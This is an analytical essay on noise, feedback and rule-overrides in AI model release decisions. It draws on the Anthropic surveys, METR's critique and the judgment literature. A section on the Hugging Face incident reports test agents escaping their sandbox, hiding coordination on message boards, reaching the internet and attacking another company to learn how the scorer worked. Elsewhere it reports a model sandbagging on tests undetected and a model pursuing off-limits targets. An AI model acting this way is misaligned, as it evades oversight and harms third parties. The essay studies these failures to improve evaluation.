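Individual radiologists miss between none and more than half of the cancers in the mammograms they read, according to strategy+business. This range probably overstates the differences in skill, since some of it reflects different thresholds for flagging a possible cancer. But whether a patient's suspicious shadow is followed up still depends on which radiologist reads the mammogram.

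### When disagreement is useful

Noise is by definition unwanted, and Kahneman agreed in an interview with The Conversation that diversity of opinion is often desirable. Critics of noise reduction go further and argue that some of what looks like noise in an audit is worth keeping.

Assessors who read the same file in an audit may disagree because one of them understands it better. In the first example above, assessor E gave the highest estimate and was closest to the truth. Suppose the company withholds any model with a risk above 15%. E would rightly have withheld this one, and the other four would have released it. If the company picked one assessor at random, it would make the right decision one time in five. If it averaged all five estimates, it would get 12% and release the model every time. Averaging makes the estimate more accurate here but the decision worse, because the group is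 biased toward low estimates and its average falls below 15%. Sibony recommends choosing better judges as well as averaging, and Cooke's test questions are one way to look for them.

Disagreement can also come from differences in values. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they wanted each sentence to achieve, and a majority named the same aim in only 3 of the 16 cases. In half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public gave significantly longer terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation gave shorter ones. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) notes that disagreement among reviewers of scientific work "does not in itself imply system failure", since they may value different qualities in research. Two people judging an AI model might both put the risk at 5% and still disagree about whether 5% is acceptable. A company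 should settle that by deciding how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless delay, rather than by averaging the two verdicts, which would hide the disagreement.

The other main objection is that making assessors agree can lead them all to make the same mistake. Sibony recommends algorithms to eliminate noise, but concedes that they may introduce a systematic bias, which he calls "a very serious issue". If every AI developer relied on the same test and it missed some danger, they would all release dangerous models. If they used different tests and different people, one of them might notice the danger.

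But variation between companies is risky when a single release is enough to cause the harm. Suppose five companies have each built a similarly dangerous model, and each company's delegate has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, because a release requires only one delegate to be too permissive.

Within a company, the same arithmetic can favor safety. If each of two delegates has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model and they judge independently, requiring both to approve lowers that chance to 4%. But if each would clear a safe model 80% of the time, both would clear it only 64% of the time. Requiring two approvals is therefore more cautious, and it helps most if the second delegate has not heard what the first one thinks.

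### Anthropic's staff surveys

Panels of outside specialists, such as SaferAI's two workshop groups, have disagreed widely about AI risk. Two staff surveys at Anthropic give some idea of how much people inside a company disagree. Anthropic used both to help judge whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher there, after its automated tests had become too easy to settle the question. The survey results come from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are Anthropic's public reports on the models' abilities and safety.

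| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 18, mostly very heavy users of the company's coding tool | 16, from a wider range of jobs |
| Question | Could the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Was it more likely than not that three months of better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
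| Answers | None said yes, though 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | At first, 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely and 2 said the model could already do it |
| Estimated gain in own productivity | Median 100%, mean 220% | 30% to 700%, median 100%, mean 152% |
| Standard for ruling out the threshold | Fewer than half say yes, and median productivity less than triples | None set in advance |

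The productivity estimates vary enormously, but some of that variation may be real, because the staff do different jobs and a model may help one person much more than another. The question about replacing a researcher is a better test of disagreement, although for Opus 4.6 people answered it about their own area of work. Based on their first answers, two randomly chosen respondents would have disagreed 46% of the time about whether the model could become a replacement within three months.

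Anthropic then contacted the five people who had said it could, or that it already was one. Several had given other answers that contradicted this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold.

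METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found problems with the survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question again. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at 1%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. A heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged staff to give reassuring answers.

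It was reasonable to check whether people had misunderstood the question, but Anthropic made a mistake by checking only the people who had given worrying answers. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, or would have become more worried on reflection, Anthropic would not have found out. Correcting errors in only one direction reduces noise but adds bias, and makes the final agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher whom Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was more worried about groupthink and social pressure among employees.

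METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and letting respondents give any percentage.

### A noise audit for release decisions

A developer could run a proper audit in the weeks between major releases. It would need perhaps ten files, each summarizing a model's test results, its safeguards and the specialists' comments. Most could be based on earlier models, with enough details changed that staff wouldn't recognize them. Everyone who might advise on or make a release decision, plus a few outsiders, would read the files alone. For each file, they would estimate the probability of a specified harm, then say whether they would release, restrict or withhold the model, and why. Asking for the probability and the verdict separately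 would show whether people disagree about the danger or about how much danger to accept.

The insurance index would not work well for very small probabilities, because it can never exceed 200%. Estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would score 196%, and changing the second estimate to 1 in 10 million would raise the score only slightly. A better measure would be how many times larger one estimate is than the other, taking the median over all pairs. For the verdicts, the company could count how often two people would have decided differently.

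The company could include one or two files twice, several weeks apart, to measure occasion noise. It could also borrow a technique from the New York study, which gave half of the judges a slightly different version of some cases. For example, half of the assessors might read that a competitor is about to launch a similar model. If they judge the same test results to be less dangerous than the other half do, commercial pressure is probably affecting their assessment of the risk. An ordinary noise audit would not detect this if all the assessors felt the pressure equally.

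Ten files would take each person several days, and even a good summary leaves out things a specialist would notice when testing the model directly. But the written reasons could be useful immediately. If they showed that several assessors had different thresholds in mind, as some of Anthropic's staff did, the company could reduce the noise by rewriting the question before asking anyone else.

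## Whether AI release decisions give assessors a chance to learn

Even if a noise audit brought a developer's assessors into close agreement, they could all be wrong. To become accurate, they would need signs reliably linked to the outcome, plenty of cases, and prompt feedback on each case, as Kahneman and Klein's fire commanders and nurses had. The decision to release an AI model offers very little of this, but some of the smaller judgments that go into it offer much more, and a delegate could become good at those.

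### Do the tests predict harm?

A test result is a useful sign of danger only if dangerous models are more likely to produce it than harmless ones. Biology tests used to meet this condition fairly well, but now they do so badly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue convincingly that a model's risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

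A test can lose its value without changing. Suppose a model that could really help someone make a biological weapon would pass 95% of the time. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a dangerous model is 19 times as likely to pass as a harmless one. Once harmless models become good enough at biology that 90% of them pass, a dangerous model is only about 1.06 times as likely to pass, and the delegate learns almost nothing from the result.

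Anthropic looked for better evidence by supporting a long trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A late result can still be useful if it shows that the old model gave novices a lot of help, because its successors probably give at least as much. But a finding that the old model gave little help is only weak evidence that newer models do the same.

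Hacking is easier to test, because a company can let a model attack real software on its own computers without hurting anybody. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Specialists then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways to break into both. Attacking real software is much closer to the danger people worry about than answering any set of biology questions.

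Even a realistic test can mislead if the model deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without being caught. Nobody has shown that it does this without being told to, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have produced it on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which compares companies' safety practices, judged that the validity of their risk evaluations was generally weak.

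### Six decisions a year

Between November 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI launched or substantially updated at least six models whose hacking abilities needed a careful look:

- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, which appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.
- The first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical, in February.
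- A more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security companies and researchers in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).
- GPT-5.6 Sol, also in 2026.
- GPT-6 Astra in September.
- GPT-6 Cyber in November, which OpenAI announced two months after Astra.

Including minor versions would raise the number of release decisions, but they give a delegate less to judge. The federal judges in the New York sentencing study each passed about 60 sentences a year, so a delegate at OpenAI would need ten years to decide as many cases as one of those judges decided in a year.

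The six cases also differ from one another more than sentences do. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's models solved 27% of a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and 76% that November. A delegate who had just got used to models that failed most of the puzzles then had to judge models that solved most of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

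Assessors may also leave before they have seen many cases. One who leaves after two years will have worked on about a dozen major releases. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What a clean record proves

An AI catastrophe is unlikely to follow any particular release, so a delegate will usually have a clean record whether or not they have any skill. We can calculate how much such a record is worth. Suppose a developer has made *n* releases without a catastrophe, and each had the same probability *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, we set this chance to 5%, a common statistical cutoff:

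*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. A failure rate above this limit would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

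A developer that makes six releases a year needs more than three years to reach 20. Even if none of those 20 leads to catastrophe, the developer can't rule out a 1 in 8 risk of catastrophe per release. At the same rate, ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take 500 years without a catastrophe.

The true rate may be far below the limit, but a short record does little to distinguish between the low rates that people argue about. A developer with a 1 in 100 risk per release has an 82% chance of completing 20 releases without an incident, and one with a 1 in 1,000 risk has a 98% chance. After three years without an incident, someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to about 55%.

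Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that all 20 releases were equally risky, when the early models were much weaker than the latest. If only the last three releases resemble the next one, the upper limit is 63%. The figures also assume that the company would notice every failure. If it would notice only half, the upper limit after 20 releases doubles to about 28%.

Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance tend to acquire an illusion of skill, and cite finance as a rich source of examples. Fund managers have some bad years, but a delegate could go a whole career without a bad outcome even if none of their judgments were good.

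### Models that nobody releases

A delegate who withholds a model doesn't find out whether it would have done harm, just as managers seldom learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for approved cases.

Suppose a delegate has judged 20 models, released 16 and withheld 4, and no disaster has followed. The table shows three situations that could have produced this record.

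| What was true | Dangerous models among the 16 released | Dangerous models among the 4 withheld | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent judgment | 0 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Needless caution | 0 | 0 | No dangers to catch | 20% |
| Luck | 1, which nobody has yet misused | 1 | 50% | 17% |

The delegate's experience is the same in all three cases, so they can't learn which kind of assessor they are. More years of the same work wouldn't help, because they wouldn't find out what the withheld models would have done if released.

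A bank can test its rejections by lending to a few applicants it would normally turn down and seeing who repays. Nobody should try this with models they believe could cause mass deaths. A restricted release is safer, but it only tests the model with selected users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. If those companies use it without incident, Anthropic will learn little about what criminals would have done with it. Extra safeguards also make a good outcome hard to interpret. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025. If nobody uses its models to make such a weapon, the protections may have worked or may never have been needed.

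A rival's release of a similar model would be more informative, and so would the company's own later release. But people may still disagree about the lesson. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in early 2019 and released it later that year. According to Fortune (2025), the company's former policy lead Miles Brundage accused it six years later of "rewriting history" about that launch. Everyone in the dispute knew that GPT-2 had caused no catastrophe, but that couldn't settle whether caution had been reasonable, because even a sensible precaution against a 5% risk will prove unnecessary 95% of the time.

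### The break-in at Hugging Face

Companies sometimes learn about models they never release, because they use them internally first. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent (a copy of a model working by itself) must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they could install software through a shared internal server. Agents found that they could also use this server to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

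METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents joined the main message board and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents of a model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of the work, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part.

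#### What the company learned

OpenAI learned from the break-in that at least two of its judgments were wrong. It had tested the barrier around the agents and thought it was sound, but the agents got through by combining several previously unknown flaws. It had also concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were training runs and staff's use of its newest models, so nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

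The incident also bears on the disagreement between the two SaferAI workshop groups, one of which thought that skill at isolated hacking puzzles says little about real attacks. OpenAI (2026), in its first account of the break-in, concluded that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". I would not treat this as a complete answer to that group, since

 few criminals could run thousands of agents at once with most safeguards switched off. But it is the best evidence so far that the skill carries over.

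#### Slow and disputed feedback

The warning took a long time to reach the right people. An agent left the first message on the server on May 12, and an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. When heavy agent activity crashed the server in early July, the leaders handling the crash did not understand what that team had seen. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents set up a new board on July 8. OpenAI's security staff began to uncover the activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

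OpenAI's first explanation also needed correcting. In July it wrote that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they could generate the right answers, but they acted on the assumption that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they had no need to attack another company.

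This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, whereas removing impossible tasks might have helped. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR's account also has limits. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate and could redact non-public information, and METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

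Even the break-in didn't settle how dangerous Sol was. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI still said Sol had been assessed at the High level, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Both positions are defensible, because a different model led the attack and neither model had its usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that Sol's ordinary ChatGPT setup could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less common. The break-in is therefore much better evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests than about whether it should have released Sol.

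#### A new test

OpenAI then turned the incident into a test, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting tempting but off-limits targets nearby. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and that Astra never did. Feedback should work this way, because the next assessor can look for a sign that nobody was checking in June.

The 3/*n* limit also applies to test runs. If Astra had behaved well in 100 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. At that rate, 300 of every 10,000 would misbehave, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

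### Judgments that get quick answers

Assessors get better feedback on much of their daily work than on the release decision. If they predict how often a new model will resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its restrictions), they can check the prediction within days. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also retries old jailbreaks on new models, so assessors see the same kind of problem repeatedly. The main weakness of this feedback is that criminals who find a new jailbreak won't report it, so assessors may come to overestimate the safeguards.

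Forecasts can look better tested than they are. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton 2025, *OpenAI*), and by February it had deployed one that it treated as High. But OpenAI itself decided how to treat the model, so this was a weak test of the forecast. Predicting the model's score on a named evaluation would have allowed a stronger test.

Assessors can also learn from incidents that happen during use. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, write that OpenAI set up a process in September for staff to report safety problems internally. According to The Decoder, METR has urged all AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst, and has documented dozens across the industry. Assessors who studied all of these would see far more cases than any one company's releases provide. They still wouldn't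 know how often a minor incident leads to a catastrophe, so a company that halved its incidents could not assume it had halved the risk of catastrophe.

| Judgment | When the answer comes | Could assessors become skilled? |
|---|---|---|
| What a model will score on a test | Days | Yes |
| How long safeguards will resist hired testers | Days or weeks | Yes, for familiar kinds of attack |
| Whether a monitoring alert is a real problem | Hours or days | Yes, if someone also checks cases that raised no alert |
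| How much a model helps novices in a realistic trial | Months | Perhaps, if developers share results |
| How much misuse will follow a release | Months, and only for misuse that someone detects | Partly |
| Whether a withheld model would have done harm | Usually never | No |
| How likely a release is to cause a catastrophe | Perhaps never | No |

The fourth row is the one developers could improve most, by pooling their trials, as they would also have to do for Cooke's test questions. If five companies each ran four trials a year, an assessor would have 20 predictions a year to make and check. The trials would have to be quick, though, or the results would still arrive after the models had changed.

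## Cases the rule did not foresee

An assessor will sometimes know something about a new model that the company's release policy doesn't cover. A model may qualify for release under the policy because it passed every safeguard test, even though the assessor has just seen an outsider get past all the safeguards with one sentence. Even the strongest supporters of mechanical rules agree that people should depart from the rule in such a case. They disagree with defenders of discretion mainly about how often such cases arise.

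### The broken leg

Meehl raised the problem himself in 1954. In Grove and Meehl's version, a sociologist has a formula for predicting whether people will go to the movies on a certain night, and it gives Professor X an 84% chance of going this Friday. The sociologist then learns that X broke a thighbone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick to the formula's prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare for a researcher to bother with.

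A formula can reasonably leave out any one rare fact, but together such facts can affect many cases. If there are 50 of them, each independent of the others and present in 1% of cases, about 40% of cases will contain at least one. A researcher can't simply add them all to the formula, because even ten yes-or-no facts divide cases into 1,024 groups, many of which would be too small to give a reliable rate.

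Meehl nevertheless thought people should rarely override a formula for this reason. Anyone can check that X is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast is unlikely to go out for the evening. But a parole board that ignores a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed may be wrong about the change, and even if it is right, nobody knows how much such a change reduces the chance of a new offense.

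Grove and Meehl also have an argument from arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about the same 100 patients and agree on 80 of them. They are equally accurate on those 80, so the other 20 decide which of them does better overall. If the clinician were right about 12 of the 20, the formula would be right about only 8 and would lose. Clinicians rarely beat formulas in the studies, so they can't usually have been right when the two disagreed. (Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' exceptions tend to be wrong. That is a little too strong for the many studies that ended in a tie, where the disagreements must have come out about even.)

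But clinicians often disagree with a formula because they have weighed the same facts differently, or less consistently, and not because they think they have found a broken leg. Suppose that 4 of the 20 disagreements were deliberate exceptions and the clinician was right about 3 of them, but was right about only 5 of the other 16. The clinician was then right in 8 cases and the formula in 12, even though the exceptions helped. Had the clinician followed the formula in those 4 cases, the clinician would have been right in only 6 of the 20. Grove and Meehl accept that this could be happening. They suggest that clinicians should generally follow the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this advice.

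Memory makes it hard for people to judge how well their own exceptions to a rule have worked. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". An assessor will remember for years a hunch that exposed a real danger, but may soon forget ten that came to nothing.

### How sure an assessor needs to be

Let *q* be the probability that a perceived exception is real. Let *G* be the gain from an override (a decision to depart from the rule) if the exception is real, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Overriding beats following the rule, on average, when:

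*q × G > (1 − q) × L, or equivalently q > L ÷ (G + L)*

If the gain and the loss are equal, the assessor needs to be more than 50% sure.

Real exceptions are rare, so *q* may be much lower than the assessor thinks. Suppose 20 cases in 1,000 contain a real exception, and the assessor notices 16 of them. The assessor also wrongly sees an exception in 10% of the other 980 cases, or 98 cases. Only 16 of the 114 perceived exceptions are real, so *q* is about 14%. The table shows what happens if the assessor acts on all 114.

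| | Gain if the exception is real | Loss if it isn't | *q* needed | Net result of 114 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 1 | 1 | 50% | −82 |
| Mistaken overrides are cheap | 10 | 1 | 9% | +62 |
| Mistaken overrides are costly | 1 | 10 | 91% | −964 |

A developer could face the situation in either of the last two rows. A mistaken override does little harm if the policy says to release a model, a specialist suspects that the tests missed something, and the company takes a few extra weeks to look. It does much more harm if the policy says to withhold the model and the delegate decides that the alarming test result was a fluke. An assessor with a 14% chance of being right in both situations should override the policy in the first and follow it in the second. A company therefore has good reason to make it much easier to stop a release than to push one through.

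The condition leads to odd decisions when the stakes are more extreme. If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, an assessor needs to be only 0.1% sure of a danger to hold a model back. Almost any worry is at least that plausible, so the company would again withhold everything. Investigating the worry quickly would be better, because it would keep the loss small and improve the assessor's estimate of *q*.

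### What people add to a formula

Whether experts should have a say depends partly on whether their extra information improves decisions more than their inconsistency harms them. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that an organization needs to know whether human judgment can improve the best algorithm it could realistically use, and that comparing the average accuracy of people and an algorithm often doesn't answer this. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) shows that an expert can have useful information that the algorithm lacks and still predict much less accurately.

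An expert can be less accurate than a formula and still be worth including. Suppose the formula's typical error is *m* and the expert's is *h*, neither is biased, and their errors are independent. The average of their two forecasts has a mean squared error of (*m*² + *h*²)/4. This is smaller than the formula's own *m*² as long as *h*² is less than 3*m*², so the expert's typical error can be up to about 1.7 times the formula's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3 times.

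Business forecasting provides some evidence that this works. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared simple statistical models with managers in five forecasting situations. In all five, a combination of the two forecast better than either alone. On average, its R², the share of variation that a forecast explains, was 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better of the two alone. The paper also examined the simplest combination, 50% model and 50% manager.

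Later studies of forecasting found similar results. Petropoulos and colleagues (2018) had almost 700 people, some of them professional forecasters, choose which statistical model to use for a series of data. The participants did about as well as a standard algorithm for choosing models, and they avoided the worst models more often. Combining their choices with the algorithm's worked better than using either alone. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* covers sales forecasts for individual products. Experts tend to be biased in these forecasts, but averaging their forecasts with a model's can still help. The paper splits each expert's forecast into a part that an equation could reproduce and a remainder that comes from intuition. An organization might well want the intuition without the errors in the reproducible part.

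These results are more favorable to experts than most of the studies of clinicians, but they don't support giving experts the final decision. When a manager's forecast and the formula's are weighted equally, the manager can move the result only halfway toward their own figure. This halves both the harm from a mistaken exception and the benefit of a correct one. For example, averaging the formula's 84% with the sociologist's 0% still gives Professor X, who is in a hip cast, a 42% chance of going to the movies.

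Some evidence suggests that experts can also improve a forecast by adjusting it directly. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared economists' adjusted forecasts with the same models' mechanical forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions.

#### Bail judges

Judges who decide on bail see the defendant and hear the lawyers, so they have plenty of information that never reaches a database. In New York City, they must predict whether a defendant who is released will return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on the city's records and compared its choices with the judges'. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime (here mainly failure to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing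 by up to 41.9% without more crime. In their estimates, all types of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem again. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed it by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers can use the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as jailed. The other 80 were released, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. This method can only simulate making a lenient judge stricter. Any simulation that frees people whom judges jailed has to estimate how they would have behaved, so the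 largest gains are less certain than the general finding that the algorithm ranked defendants better.

Judges might also have had good reasons that the records don't show. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested whether any private information could justify their decisions. Suppose a judge frees some defendants with bad records, half of whom miss court, and jails some with good records. Suppose also that outcomes for similar people released by more lenient judges show that at most 20% of the jailed group would have missed court. Swapping equal numbers between the two groups would then have led to fewer missed court dates, whatever the judge knew about each person. Judges might also have wanted to be lenient toward some people, such as younger defendants, so Rambachan and Ludwig repeated the test under several assumptions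 about what judges care about.

The test covered the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes that no private information could explain. They treated safe and risky defendants too much alike. The clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. No judge failed the test on defendants in the middle, but passing it doesn't prove that a judge's information was useful.

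Replacing the error-prone judges with a statistical rule in every case had mixed results. It helped under most assumptions about how harmful it is to jail someone needlessly, but over a middle range of those assumptions the rule did no better than the judges or did worse. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, found that using the rule only where judges made systematic mistakes was better than leaving things as they were. The rule helped most when a defendant's record pointed clearly one way, rather than in borderline cases, probably because a judge needs a very good reason to go against a clear record and often didn't have one. An AI developer should be similarly wary of a delegate who explains away a clearly alarming test result.

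### When every case is new

Rambachan and Ludwig warn that their results may not hold today, because their cases date from 2008 to 2013 and New York changed its bail law in 2019. An algorithm trained on those cases learned from defendants under the old law, as did any judge on the bench at the time. People who want more discretion in a changing field tend to notice this problem only in the algorithm. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, for example, points out that models predict poorly when there is little historical data and are slow to reflect changing conditions. An expert with little history to learn from may predict just as badly.

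*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes a setting in one such field where people and the algorithm performed about equally well. But the people who could tell when the algorithm would help were mostly those who forecast accurately anyway. If that is generally true, the people who most need a rule are also the worst at judging when to ignore it.

AI developers face an extreme version of the problem, since each major model can do things that no earlier one could. But newness alone doesn't make every model a broken-leg case or justify letting experienced people at the company decide each time, because it has only one of the two features that make the broken leg convincing. It is easy to verify that a model is new, just as it is easy to verify that X is in a cast. But a hip cast also tells us that X will stay at home, while newness doesn't tell us whether the policy has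 judged the model too harshly or too leniently. A delegate could therefore cite newness as easily to release the model as to withhold it.

Particular facts about a new model can pass both tests. If engineers find the answers to a hacking evaluation in the model's training data, anyone can check the discovery, and everyone would agree that the score probably overstates the model's skill. Making that exception takes no special talent for judging AI. An exception made because a model "feels different" from the last one is much harder to defend, unless the assessor can say what the difference is and why it matters.

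Grove and Meehl think uniqueness is never a good reason to reject general rules, since every explosion is unique yet still obeys the laws of chemistry. This is a good reply to a clinician who won't use statistics because each patient is different, but a weaker one to an AI developer. Chemists had tested their laws on a great many explosions, and nobody has comparable laws for AI, so a developer can't assume that a threshold written for last year's models will suit this year's.

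But rejecting the old threshold does not justify relying on intuition instead. The specialists who wrote the threshold and the delegate who wants to ignore it have mostly learned from the same few models. If those models are a poor guide to the next one, they are a poor guide for both. The delegate can't consistently dismiss past models as a basis for the policy while relying on personal experience with them.

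People can notice that something is wrong before they know what it is, and this is their one real advantage over rules. The fire officer in Klein's study who ordered a crew out of a strangely quiet house couldn't say what was wrong, but leaving would have done little harm if he was mistaken. This kind of intuition justifies stopping to find out more, but it wouldn't have justified confidently ordering the crew further in.

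A company can turn the officer's response into a policy by defaulting to caution. If neither the rule nor the experts can reliably judge a model's risk, the company holds the model back or restricts it until more is known. Although this doesn't improve anyone's predictions of what the model will do, it commits the company in advance to risk delaying or restricting a safe model rather than releasing a dangerous one.

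Unfamiliar models also call for caution for a mathematical reason when the harm is rare. Suppose that under a company's policy, a model's risk of serious harm is estimated at 1%, and missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a needless delay. The company should then withhold a model if the risk is above about 2%, so it should release this one. Now suppose the model is so unfamiliar that the estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The risk is then either 0.1% or 10%, which averages to about 5%, so the company should withhold the model. The average rises because an underestimate by a factor of ten adds 9 percentage points to the risk, while an overestimate by the same factor removes only 0.9.

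The result assumes that the company is as likely to have underestimated the risk by a given factor as to have overestimated it by that factor. If its past estimates had nearly always been too high, the argument would be much weaker. Defaulting to caution also becomes a bigger drawback the more often the company does it, and if every model counts as new, the company will delay every model. It should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would end a delay, such as a month of restricted use and a particular set of tests. Otherwise the delay could last indefinitely, because waiting doesn't make the model any more like its predecessors.

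## What happens when people may overrule a rule

Grove and Meehl advised clinicians to depart from a formula only rarely. Since then, many organizations have given staff a score and the authority to overrule it, and researchers have followed up tens of thousands of these overrides. Most made predictions worse. Some people overruled well, though, and knowing how they differed from the rest helps in deciding how much freedom to give a delegate.

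### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. Training took several weeks, but the median worker left after 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay longer. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating but could still hire anyone.

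NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the study, reports that workers stayed about 15% longer after a firm introduced the test. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever one of the 445 managers hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people hired stayed about 5% less time, or roughly five days for the median worker. In the firms that measured output, managers who made more exceptions didn't get more productive workers.

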